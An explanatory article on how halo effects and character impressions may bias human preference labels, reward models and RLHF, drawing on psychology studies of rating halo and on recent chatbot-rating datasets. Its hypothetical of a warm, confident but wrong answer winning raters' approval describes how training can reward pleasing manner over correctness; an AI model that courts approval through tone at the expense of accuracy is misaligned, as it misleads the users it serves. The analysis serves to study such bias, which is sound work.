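# Halo effects and global character judgments in human preference data for language models

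## Preference labels, reward models and the halo effect

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions, partly by using human judgments. A developer shows a person two answers to the same question, the person picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like that one. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

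The halo effect, a concept from psychology, is the influence of an overall impression of someone, or of one striking quality, on how people rate that person's other qualities. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites work on it going back to a 1920 paper by Thorndike. If people are prone to the effect when they read a chatbot's answers, the preference labels that developers train on partly measure how good the assistant seems overall, while developers take them to measure how well each answer does its task.

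### What a preference label records

In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which molecules in the air scatter the shorter blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. Answer B attributes it to how light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff", and adds that "it's basically just physics". The rater (the person who compares or scores answers, also called an annotator) picks A. That choice, stored with the prompt and the two answers, is a preference label.

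A is plainly the better answer, both because it names the mechanism and because it sounds like someone who knows the subject. B explains nothing and sounds like someone who made no effort. A rater would give the same label whether the explanation or the impression of the writer influenced their choice.

In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert gives another example, in which a rater prefers a longer answer to the bare "Paris." The longer answer names the same city but adds that it has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. Most raters would have to look up the date before they could count it in the answer's favour.

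A label also marks the chosen answer only as better than the alternative shown. Both answers may be wrong, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF.

Professional labelling involves more than clicking on the better answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA, used more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Three to five raters judged each pair of answers independently, on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and justified their judgment in a sentence or two. The guidelines also call for attribute ratings, which score correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness out of five points each. Raters could check facts with a search engine but not a chatbot.

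The guidelines include detailed instructions to keep raters focused on the task. In one worked example, the user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. An answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that gets both of those right but names England, because the user asked for the winner. Length should usually have no direct effect on the choice, and a tie should go to the shorter answer. The guidelines also put the overall helpfulness rating first and base the strength of the preference on it. This is sensible, because someone has to weigh the qualities against each other, and it is not itself a halo effect. But it makes the label an overall judgment by design, and stray impressions can most easily affect judgments of that kind.

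### From labels to a reward model, and from there to the chatbot

People can't score every answer a language model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the classic method, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The researchers removed the last layer of a language model, which turns the model's internal state into words, and trained the rest to produce a single number from a prompt and an answer. Raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

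The link between the numbers and the labels is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers item A to item B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as exp(r), where r is the item's score, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that about 73 raters in 100 would choose A. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts.

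The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, the loss is about 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is about 1.31. Either way, training raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The adjustment is stronger when the model gave the choice a lower probability. Its strength is proportional to one minus that probability, which is 0.27 if the rater chose A and 0.73 if the rater chose B.

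This formula does not include the reason for a choice. Wang and colleagues' raters did write reasons, about half of which mention correctness in some form, but the standard loss uses only which answer won. Some developers have also used how strongly raters preferred it. Meta added a margin for strong preferences in Llama 2 and dropped it in Llama 3. If raters prefer accurate answers over thousands of pairs, the reward model lowers its loss by scoring accuracy, and the same is true of warmth. Lambert describes the result as a compression of helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste into one number.

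The last step uses that number to train the chatbot itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this would push the policy towards whatever odd text happens to score highest. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, so that the policy maximises

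average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how much that movement costs. The reward has a good deal of leverage even so. When Wang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against one of their reward models, its score on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-turn tasks with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, rose from 8.29 to 9.24 out of 10.

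Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that, for the best policy under the objective above, an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference, so a developer can fit the policy directly to the labels without reinforcement learning, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out.

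### The halo effect and character judgments

According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), people who code or score material show a halo effect when their overall impression of a target influences their ratings on specific dimensions. Chen and colleagues, following a long line of research on judgment, explain that raters need an impression because a reader cannot observe a quality such as informativeness directly. The reader infers it from cues, which are observable features of the text such as its length, confidence or warmth.

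In a hypothetical example, a parent in Europe tells a chatbot that their daughter wants to know why summer is hotter than winter. One answer warmly praises the idea of exploring the question together, confidently explains that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, and suggests a game with a lamp and an orange. The other, in two plain sentences, gives the tilt of the Earth's axis as the cause and adds that the Earth is farthest from the Sun in early July. The first answer is wrong, but a rater who already sees its writer as a kind and knowledgeable teacher may give it full marks for correctness without questioning the claim about distance.

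A rater who gives a warm but wrong explanation a high mark for correctness may be showing a halo effect, or may simply share the misconception. We can test for a halo effect by changing the tone and keeping the claims the same. If the same explanation in flat prose would have got a lower mark for correctness, the tone was affecting the mark. A correlation between ratings of warmth and correctness across many answers is also weak evidence of a halo effect, because good qualities often do occur together (psychologists call this true halo).

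A character judgment is about what kind of agent produced the answer, for instance a patient, honest or caring one, rather than how well the answer does the task. It can contribute to a halo effect, as it does in the example, but either can occur without the other. A rater could spot the mistake about distance, mark the answer down for correctness, and still prefer it because its author seems like someone a child should talk to. The preference label would then go to the wrong explanation without any halo effect on correctness. A tidy layout could also make an answer look more accurate than it is without the rater forming any idea of its author. Warmth may even be part of the task, since the parent wanted something to tell a child, so a label that rewards it is not always a mistake.

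Halo also differs from noise, which is plentiful in preference data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in the public dataset PRISM received ratings across the entire scale, and suggests that the aspect of quality that dominates a rating may depend on what is salient at the moment. Random variation like this tends to average out over many labels. But if raters share a liking for a certain manner, it biases the labels in the same direction every time, and collecting more labels does not correct the bias.

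### The answer, its author and the character on the page

A rater who picks the better of two answers might be judging the answer, the model that wrote it, or the character that the answer seems to express. These judgments are easy to conflate, which causes a good deal of confusion.

Developers ask annotators to judge the answer. That judgment should change if someone edits the answer, for example by correcting the sentence about the Sun, but not if the same words come from a different system.

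Judging the model means forming a view of the system behind the text, and evidence for that view can come from outside the text. Lambert mentions that users can think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast. A similar problem can arise statistically, even if nobody is prejudiced. Stronger models write better answers, and they may also write warmer or longer ones. In Wang and colleagues' dataset, the two answers to a prompt always come from two different models, so every preference for an answer is also a preference for one model over another. An apparent preference for warmth might therefore only reflect a preference for stronger models. Researchers want to know the within-model effect, which is the effect of an answer's features after accounting for the general strength of the model that wrote it.

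Chen and colleagues analysed PRISM, in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, the model's identity and the answer's position on the screen accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings. Adding twelve measured features of the text, including length and relevance to the prompt, raised this to 25.6%. These figures don't show that people mostly rate the model, because a model's identity also stands in for everything about its answers that the twelve features miss, including whether they are correct. When people compared two answers from the same model, the weights that Chen and colleagues had estimated for the features predicted the preferred answer in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, compared with 50% by chance, so there is a small within-model effect in these data.

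The character that comes across in an answer is different from both the model and the answer's content. Lambert's second lecture shows a model instructed to reply as a friendly chatbot in the style of a pirate. Without the instruction, the same model would come across as someone else, while another model given the instruction would come across as much the same pirate. A character can also carry over between unrelated tasks. A warm and assured manner suits both an explanation of the seasons and a cover letter, though the explanation itself would be useless in the letter. When a model shows a set of traits and manners together across different tasks, that set is its persona.

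Do preference labels reflect raters' impressions of the assistant, beyond how well its answers do their tasks? If so, would training on them push a model towards a single persona? It might not, because the reward model receives the prompt along with the answer. It could learn that raters like warmth in a reply to a worried parent but have no use for it in a database query.

Human labels are only part of the training signal. Lambert writes that by 2026 many teams were using preferences from other models in place of human ones. Developers can also produce labels automatically where a program can check the result, as with a sum or an instruction to start every sentence with the letter g. Lambert treats human preference as the signal to use when there is no right answer. Some developers also use written principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave,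 although Lambert notes that outsiders cannot check how far the data and the finished model follow it. Wang and colleagues combined several of these methods by giving a model judge (a language model that scores answers in place of a human rater) a written rubric for helpfulness and then training it to match the human scores. How much each source contributes to the latest models is not public, and Lambert says that even the balance between human and AI preference data is unknown.

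## How a halo arises in human ratings, and how to tell it from qualities that go together

Psychologists learned most of what they know about the halo effect from ratings of people, such as soldiers, employees and teachers. Attribute ratings of a chatbot's answers have the same form. In both cases, a rater scores a performance on several qualities, and someone else must work out whether the scores measure those qualities or the rater's overall opinion.

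### Officers and lecturers

In a 1915 study of industrial workers, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of quite different traits rose and fell together (Thorndike, 1920). He then found the same pattern in the US Army, whose rating plan asked for separate scores for qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and for an officer's general value to the service. Wells had referred to the pattern in 1909 and Webb in 1915, but Saal (1980) treats Thorndike's work as one of the first landmarks.

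The early textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives Thorndike's figures for one rater who scored 137 aviation cadets. The ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with those for physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. (A correlation of 0 means two sets of ratings have no linear relation, and 1 means they have a perfect positive one.) For the next three raters he looked at, physique had an average correlation of 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character.

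Thorndike thought such correlations were too high and, more interestingly, too even. Intelligence plausibly has a lot to do with leadership and little to do with physique, so in accurate ratings it should correlate much more strongly with leadership. The two correlations differed by only 0.07. Raters would produce this kind of flat pattern if they let a single opinion of each cadet influence all of his scores.

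Thorndike also compared officers' total scores with ratings of their technical skill as pilots. Flying is a specialised ability, so he expected its correlation with general merit as an officer to be at most about 0.40. The average across eight raters was 0.67, even though random error in the ratings should have lowered it. Still, the 0.40 was an estimate, and both measures were ratings. Thorndike would have seen much the same result if good officers really did make good pilots.

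Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, argued that correlations of this kind cannot show that the effect exists, because differences in raters' tastes could also produce them. Suppose a football player likes hearty men and admires brawn, while a drama student likes witty men and admires lean looks. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, each student's ratings of likability and looks will correlate even though neither judgment influenced the other.

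For their experiment, they filmed two interviews of about seven minutes with the same man, a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a French accent. In one, he said he encouraged discussion and enjoyed the give and take. In the other, he said he allowed little discussion and set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Half of 118 students at the University of Michigan saw the warm version and half saw the cold one. The students then rated how much they would like him as a teacher, and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

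On an eight-point scale, average liking was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students who saw the warm version were about equally divided on his accent, while the overwhelming majority of those who saw the cold version found it irritating.

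He may have smiled more when playing the warm teacher. To check, the researchers showed the tapes without sound to another 34 students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between versions. The original difference in appearance ratings had a t value of 4.71 (the difference between the two averages, divided by its standard error). If the pictures alone had produced that difference, the t value would typically have been about 2.5 even in a group this small, but it was below 1. Visible differences therefore probably don't explain the whole effect, although they could explain some of it. The silent tapes also can't show whether he spoke with the same accent both times.

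*When You're Hot, You're Hot!* avoids this difficulty because it varied only the advance description of a lecturer. Students who expected a warm person judged him a more effective teacher, and more sociable and humorous, than did students who expected a cold one. Whether they heard that he was a professor of physical education or of social psychology made no difference.

Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak form of halo from a strong one. In the weak form, people use an impression to fill in what they don't know, such as guessing from a photograph that an attractive stranger is kind. In the strong form, an impression changes their judgment of something they have the information to judge. A rater who can't check an answer's claims is open to the weak form, while only the strong form would mislead a rater who has just looked up the facts. The lecturer experiment supports the strong form, since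 the students could see and hear everything they rated. But they rated how appealing each feature was, and a student who disliked the lecturer could truthfully report that his accent was irritating. Correctness differs from appeal because it doesn't depend on whether the reader likes the answer.

A 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, is closer to the rating of a written answer. Male students gave an essay a much higher mark when they believed an attractive woman had written it, and the difference was especially large when the essay was poor. They had the whole essay to judge, so they did not have to guess at missing information. But the researchers varied only the supposed author's looks and did not set out to change the students' general opinion of her.

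The students who watched the lecturer were also wrong about their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them whether their liking for him had affected their other ratings, and most said that it had not. They asked another 56 whether those other ratings had affected their liking. Students who had seen the cold version said that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, nearly the opposite of what had happened. The researchers concede that these students may have been partly right if the features were unattractive to begin with. Most students stuck to their denials in interviews afterwards, some of them heatedly. Asking raters to justify their choices is therefore an unreliable way to detect a halo, because a rater may sincerely cite correctness after an impression has changed how correct the answer seemed.

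### Three models of the process

*Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) describes three processes by which a halo can arise, first distinguished by Fisicaro and Lance in 1990. Eckes and Jin studied essays from a German language exam.

In the general impression model, a marker's overall opinion of the essay influences the mark for every criterion. In the salient dimension model, one feature that stands out, such as neat handwriting, influences the other marks. In the inadequate discrimination model, the marker fails to distinguish between the criteria. For example, the German exam has separate criteria for "train of thought" and "structure", but a marker who is tired or doesn't know the guidelines well might treat them as the same.

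Each model predicts something different. If general impressions are responsible, any change that improves the marker's opinion of the essay should raise all the marks, including those for criteria the change doesn't touch. If a salient feature is responsible, only a change to that feature should do so. For example, if the marker notices handwriting, a better argument would not raise the mark for vocabulary, even if it improved the marker's opinion of the essay. If poor discrimination is responsible, the marks for train of thought and structure should rise and fall together, while those for completeness and vocabulary should not, and defining the criteria better should largely fix the problem.

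The general impression and salient dimension models are hard to tell apart because neat handwriting might raise the other marks by improving the marker's general impression of the essay. One way to separate them is to compare essays that gave markers equally good general impressions. If neat handwriting still goes with higher marks for argument among these essays, it has an influence of its own. If it doesn't, its influence probably ran through the general impression.

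Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro (1994), in *Tests of three causal models of halo rater error*, compared how well the three models explained halo in actual ratings and found the general impression model the most defensible. They suspected that the result might depend on the circumstances of the rating, so Lance, LaPointe and Stewart (1994), in *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models*, set up conditions designed to bring out each kind of halo. General impressions influenced the ratings even under the conditions meant to favour salient features or poor discrimination.

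This is reasonably good evidence that general impressions matter in ratings of people and are hard to get rid of. It's weaker evidence that the other processes don't occur, since two of the three researchers worked on both studies and the attempts to induce those processes may have been too weak. The second study concludes that halo is a single phenomenon, and that psychologists should define it as the influence of a general impression on ratings of specific qualities. The broader definition is still more useful for chatbot answers, because tidy formatting that raises correctness ratings biases them whether or not it works through a general impression.

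The remedy depends on what causes the halo. Detailed guidelines with worked examples work well against inadequate discrimination, where raters fail to tell qualities apart. But they may not help a rater who understands that correctness and clarity are different and still rates both higher for an answer they like.

Developers also can't simply find and dismiss the raters who are prone to halo, because a rater who shows it on one answer may not show it on the next. *Is halo error a property of the rater* measured how consistent halo errors were from one occasion to another, on a scale where 1 would mean complete stability. In a laboratory, the average was 0.20 when the behaviour being rated changed and 0.18 when the people being rated changed as well. Ratings of real teachers also gave very low figures. Halo errors were moderately stable only when raters judged the same people in the same episodes,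 so halo seems to depend a good deal on the particular performance.

### How a real halo can stay hidden

Suppose a rater marks an answer for correctness and for clarity. A simple model of the two marks is

correctness mark = true correctness + impression + noise,

clarity mark = true clarity + impression + noise.

The impression is the same in both lines because the rater has one opinion of the answer. The noise is random and separate for each mark. Let each true quality have a variance of 1 across many answers (variance measures how widely values spread around their average), and let the correlation between the true qualities be ρ. Let h be the variance of the impression and n the variance of the noise. For now, we assume that the impression is unrelated to true quality.

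The two marks then vary together for two reasons. The true qualities contribute ρ to their covariance, and the shared impression contributes h. Each mark has a total variance of 1 + h + n. The correlation between the marks is the covariance divided by that variance:

observed correlation = (ρ + h)/(1 + h + n).

With a true correlation of 0.30 and an impression variance of 0.5, ratings without noise would have a correlation of 0.8/1.5, or 0.53. A researcher who somehow knew the true correlation would see that the ratings exaggerate it. But noise with a variance of 1.5 would lower the correlation to 0.8/3, or 0.27, which is below the true correlation even though the impression influences the ratings just as much.

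| Noise variance | Observed correlation without a halo | Observed correlation with a halo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

In the bottom row, the halo more than doubles the correlation, yet the result does not look suspicious next to the true value of 0.30. With these figures, the effects of the halo and the noise cancel out when the noise variance is about 1.17.

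Several studies found that observed correlations were lower than true ones, which some took for a "negative" halo. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* (Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe, 1990) reanalysed data from two such studies. The results supported the explanation that an ordinary, positive halo had combined with inaccurate ratings, and the paper suggested that halo might be more widespread than researchers had recently thought.

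Job performance ratings offer a check on whether a noise variance of 1.5 is realistic. Shen (2014) discusses a well-known estimate, from data on 14,650 people, that one supervisor's rating of a worker's job performance has an interrater reliability of 0.52. This is roughly the correlation one would expect between two supervisors' ratings of the same worker. Critics consider the estimate too low. If we accept it and keep the other figures from the example, the implied noise variance depends on whether the supervisors share their impressions. If their impressions are unrelated, a reliability of 0.52 implies a noise variance of only 0.42. The observed correlation between qualities would also be 0.42, visibly above 0.30. If both supervisors have the same impression, it adds to their agreement, and the same reliability implies a noise variance of 1.38. The observed correlation would then be 0.28,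 which would not reveal the halo.

Agreement between raters does not prove that a halo is absent. Raters who are all impressed by the same manner will agree more, so a developer who checks rating quality by measuring agreement will mistake their shared bias for reliability.

The model also accounts for why the correlations were so even, which bothered Thorndike. If two pairs of qualities have true correlations of 0.10 and 0.50, an impression variance of 0.5 with no noise produces correlations of 0.40 and 0.67 between their ratings. The stronger correlation is then less than twice the weaker one, rather than five times.

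### The dispute over halo measures

For much of the twentieth century, researchers tried to measure halo directly from the ratings. Fisicaro and Vance (1994), in *Comments on the Measurement of Halo*, name the two most common measures: the correlation between ratings of different qualities, which a halo should raise, and how much one person's ratings vary from quality to quality, which a halo should lower. By the second measure, someone who gives an answer 5, 5 and 5 for correctness, clarity and relevance appears to show more halo than someone who gives it 5, 2 and 4, but the answer may in fact be excellent in all three respects.

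Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, argued that every major part of the standard view of halo was either wrong or problematic. On that view, halo was a common and harmful rater error that inflated correlations because a general evaluation affected specific judgments. They called for a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research. In a passage that Eckes and Jin quote, they also said that separating true halo from illusory halo is impossible in most field settings.

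Their case against the measures is hard to answer, as the example above suggests. An observed correlation of 0.27 could come from a true correlation of 0.30 with a strong halo and a lot of noise, or from a true correlation of 0.27 with neither, and we can't tell which from the observed correlation alone. But this objection applies to a way of measuring halo, not to experiments such as the one with the Belgian instructor.

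They also have a point about harm, because the example assumed that the impression was unrelated to true quality, and a good answer often makes a good impression because it is good. With a noise variance of 1.5 and no halo, the correlation between the correctness marks and true correctness would be 0.63. An unrelated impression with a variance of 0.5 lowers that to 0.58. If the impression instead has a covariance of 0.2 with true correctness, the correlation rises to 0.65, slightly higher than with no halo, because the impression gives the rater additional, indirect evidence of correctness.

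Whether a rater's general impression is informative depends on what forms it. In *Toward understanding and quantifying halo in students' evaluation of teaching*, Michela (2022) replies to Cannon and Cipriani, who had argued that halo matters little if a university only wants to tell good teachers from bad ones, though it would matter for telling a teacher's strengths from their weaknesses. Michela answers that this argument assumes what it needs to prove. Supervisors may know a worker well enough for their general opinion to be informative, as Murphy and colleagues allow, but students' opinions of a course respond to the marks they received, the instructor's likability and even the weather.

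The same disagreement applies to preference labels. A label is an overall judgment, so a developer might not care that an impression has made the qualities behind it hard to tell apart. That is fine as long as the impression comes from things that make answers better. If it comes from a manner that raters enjoy but that doesn't help them, the overall judgment is wrong too.

True halo can be very large. People who are good at one part of their job tend to be good at the rest. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, combined 90 years of studies that reported correlations between different aspects of job performance. After correcting for halo and three other sources of measurement error, they found that a general factor, a single quantity that all the aspects have in common, still accounted for 60% of the total variance.

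They also found a good deal of halo, which inflated the correlations between aspects of performance by 33% when one supervisor did the ratings and by 63% when one colleague did. After correction for the other errors, a true correlation of 0.60 would look like 0.80 in a supervisor's ratings and 0.98 in a colleague's. Halo therefore accounts for a substantial part, but far from all, of an almost perfect correlation in a colleague's ratings. The 60% may still be too high, because any correction that detects halo by comparing raters will miss a reputation that all of them share and count it as part of the general factor.

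Eckes and Jin think that better statistics can now separate a halo from qualities that go together, which Murphy and colleagues considered impossible in most field settings. They use a model that Jin and Chiu published in 2022, which relies on some criteria being harder than others. A marker who keeps the criteria apart tends to give lower marks on the hard ones, while a marker influenced by a halo treats them all as one general criterion with one level of difficulty. The model estimates how likely each marker is to be influenced by a halo, and in simulations it classified markers correctly more than 99% of the time.

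Eckes and Jin applied the model to two sets of essays from the German exam. In one set, 18 markers scored 307 candidates on three criteria, and the model did not confidently identify any marker as showing a halo. In the other, 12 markers scored 206 candidates on nine criteria, and three markers appeared to show one. The model fit neither set better than a simpler model without a halo, and using it changed a candidate's rank by only about one place on average. Eckes and Jin note that each marker scored few essays and that most of the criteria were about equally hard, which makes a halo more difficult to detect.

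The model's narrow definition of halo is a deeper limitation. The model gives each candidate a single level of ability for all criteria, and it classes markers as showing halo if they flatten the differences in difficulty between the criteria. A marker might always score vocabulary a little lower than structure, but raise both marks for essays that make a good impression. The difference in difficulty would remain, so the model would have no basis for flagging this marker, even though an impression is driving both marks. The model also treats halo as a fixed property of the marker, despite evidence that halo errors change with the performance. The low number of halo markers in the German exam is mildly reassuring about one kind of halo among trained specialists, but it is weak evidence about the influence of impressions more generally.

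### Designs that separate halo from true quality

The most direct way to test for a halo is to change one cue and hold the substance fixed. In an experiment that Michela cites, students watched the same physics lecture delivered by either a male or a female actor. Students of both sexes rated the man's scientific knowledge and skills more highly. Because the content was the same, it can't explain the gap.

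For a chatbot's answer, the obvious cue to change is its tone, with different raters judging each version. Changing only the tone is hard, because a friendlier version may also be clearer and so deserve a higher mark for clarity. Researchers need a check like Nisbett and Wilson's silent tape, such as having separate readers list the claims in each version and confirm that they match.

Even a clean experiment showing that a confident tone raises marks for correctness doesn't establish why. Raters may be letting a good overall impression influence their marks, or they may reasonably have learned that people who sound sure are more often right. A cue that is informative on average can still mislead raters about a particular answer. The experiment also leaves open whether the cue worked through an impression of the whole answer or of its author, and whether warmth or moral character counts for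 more in such impressions.

Another approach is to have different people rate different qualities, so that one person's impression can't affect both ratings. Stanley (1961) worked out how to divide up the covariation when several raters score several traits. He reports that one rater's scores for different traits usually vary together more than different raters' scores for the same trait. In the example, with a true correlation of 0.30 and private impressions, this pattern requires an impression variance above 0.7.

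In the noisy case from the example, with private impressions, only true quality connects one person's marks for correctness with another's marks for clarity, so their covariance is 0.3 and their correlation is 0.3/3, or 0.10. When both people mark correctness, their marks have a correlation of 1/3. Dividing 0.10 by 1/3 corrects for the noise and gives 0.30, the true value. But if everyone has the same impression, the two correlations become 0.8/3 and 1.5/3, and the same calculation gives 0.53, because the method removes whatever is peculiar to each rater but not an impression they share.

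Lai and colleagues, whose work Eckes and Jin discuss, found evidence that halo may be weaker when each rater scores only one trait. They also warned that such designs cost more, and that the same features of a performance may sway every rater. For example, someone who rates a chatbot's answer only for correctness still has to read its warm opening paragraph, which could affect the rating.

Michela reports that among 29 university psychology instructors, fellow lecturers' ratings of their sociability correlated at 0.64 with students' ratings of course quality. A single rater's halo can't explain this, because different people gave the two ratings. Michela treats the correlation as a sign of how much likability affects students, but sociable instructors might teach better, which would be true halo. Correlations between separate raters can't rule that out.

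An easier variant separates the ratings in time. In *Experimental Manipulation of the Halo Effect*, Johnson and Vidulich (1956) had 18 people rate five well-known individuals on five traits, one individual a day. Another 18 rated all five individuals on one trait a day. Johnson and Vidulich concluded that halo comes partly from raters' judgment, not only from traits that go together. The groups were small, and raters probably already had opinions of these famous people that lasted all week, so spreading out the ratings may not have removed much of the halo.

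The remaining approach is to compare ratings with an independent measure of the quality. Cannon and Cipriani did this with a question about whether students could see, hear and find a seat in the lecture theatre. Answers depended on both the number of seats per student and the students' general tendency to rate things well or badly, so the same rating reflected both true quality and halo. As Michela points out, a question about seats is about as concrete as such questions get, and according to earlier reviews, concrete questions should show less halo than abstract ones, such as whether an explanation was clear.

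An independent measure can also show that ratings put two options in the wrong order. In an experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues, which Michela summarises, students randomly assigned to active learning rated their classes lower than students in traditional classes did and believed they had learned less, but they scored higher on tests. Michela's explanation is that students picture good teaching as a confident, enthusiastic performance and rate everything else to match. This may be right, but students might also mistake the effort of active learning for a lack of progress. The test scores show that the ratings were a poor measure of learning, but finding out why would take an experiment that varied the teacher's manner.

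Researchers can ask raters about qualities so absurd that the true answer is known without measurement. Serra and McNeely asked students how likely it was that their instructor owned a pet tiger or had tears with magical healing powers. Michela reports a correlation of 0.23 between a combined score for such questions and the instructor's overall rating. Some students may have been joking, or may tend to give high answers to everything, but the correlation is unlikely to reflect a real link between being a better instructor and having these qualities.

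When no objective measure exists, researchers often use expert ratings instead, but Eckes and Jin note that experts may show some halo themselves. Correctness is therefore the easiest quality to study in chatbot answers, at least where someone can look up the facts or run the code. To study clarity and helpfulness, which can't be checked this way, researchers have to rely more on controlled changes to the text.

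## How far ratings of separate qualities follow one overall judgment

Several public datasets contain both an overall judgment of a chatbot's answer and ratings of its separate qualities, usually from the same person. They show how closely the separate ratings follow the overall judgment, and where the two differ. They can't show how much of the agreement between ratings is true halo, because none of them has an independent measure of every quality.

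### HUMAINE and its single factor

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a continuing study run by Prolific, a company that sells access to paid research participants. A participant chooses a topic, and each message they type goes to two anonymous models side by side. After at least three exchanges, the participant says which model was better, or calls a tie, on four qualities: task performance and reasoning; communication style; fluidity of the interaction; and trust, ethics and safety. They also name an overall winner.

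Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models and votes up to June 2026, reports that a single factor explains 65% of the variance across the five questions. Prolific concludes that participants mostly record one overall preference, and calls this a halo effect. The report doesn't say what kind of factor analysis produced the figure. Prolific also has a commercial interest in the idea that nobody can predict human preferences without asking humans.

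The 65% sounds larger than it is. Suppose it is the share of the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the five answers that captures as much of their variance as possible. If every pair of questions has the same correlation r, that share is

(1 + 4r)/5,

so a share of 0.65 implies a correlation of about 0.56. (Some other kinds of factor analysis would put it nearer 0.65.) Even five completely unrelated questions would give a share of 20%.

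One of the five questions is a summary of the other four. If participants judged four unrelated qualities and their overall verdict was the average, the verdict would correlate at 0.50 with each quality, and the first component would account for 40% of the variance. If the four qualities correlate at r, the share becomes (2 + 3r)/5, so a correlation of only about 0.42 is enough to reach 65%. Real participants won't average their answers this neatly, but analyzing the four qualities alone would be a better test.

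Correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 could easily arise without a halo, because some models are better than others at most things. A model's rank can also differ from one quality to another. In Petrova and colleagues' rankings of 28 models, one Mistral model came second for fluidity, seventh for task performance and twelfth for trust.

Prolific also tried to predict participants' choices from measurable features of the conversations and a model judge's scores, but could not get much beyond 66% accuracy. It thinks this figure's closeness to the factor's 65% share is probably not a coincidence, and treats that share as a natural ceiling on accuracy.

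But the match between the two percentages is not evidence of a halo. They are on different scales. Guessing gets half of the choices right, so 66% accuracy is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect accuracy, while a 65% share is more than halfway from what unrelated questions would give to perfect agreement. The share also depends on the number of questions. With the same correlation of 0.56, it would be 78% for two questions and 61% for ten, yet people's choices would be no easier or harder to predict. Chen and colleagues' main statistical model ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly in PRISM, where it had to predict a single score, so no set of five questions could have limited its accuracy.

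### Split votes and ties

Comparing the ratings within each vote gives more useful evidence. Prolific took 48,864 votes with an overall winner and checked whether the participant's ratings on the four qualities matched that choice. In about 42%, the participant never preferred the losing model on a quality and called at most one quality a tie. In about 41%, the participant preferred the winner on only some of the qualities and called the rest ties. In the remaining 17% or so, the participant preferred the losing model on at least one quality.

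Only the 42% look like the result of a strong halo effect, but a careful rater would also vote this way whenever one model really was better. These participants were also the most likely to say they would use the winner again, averaging 4.52 out of 5, compared with 4.27 for those whose votes contained a contradiction. Either a large difference in quality or a strong overall impression could explain this.

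Among 9,681 participants with at least two comparisons, someone who had voted in a particular pattern was on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to repeat it with different models and topics. This need not conflict with the older finding that halo errors change with the performance being rated, because a voting pattern also depends on how readily someone calls a tie. That is a habit in how people answer surveys, and Prolific found that a participant's history helps predict it.

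The many ties on trust are evidence against a halo that spreads to every scale. In the run that Petrova and colleagues analysed, participants called a tie on trust in 65% of comparisons and an overall tie in 10%. At least 55% of comparisons therefore had an overall winner but a tie on trust. Most of these participants had a favourite and little evidence about its ethics, which are the conditions for Nisbett and Wilson's weak form of halo, yet they called a tie on trust instead of guessing.

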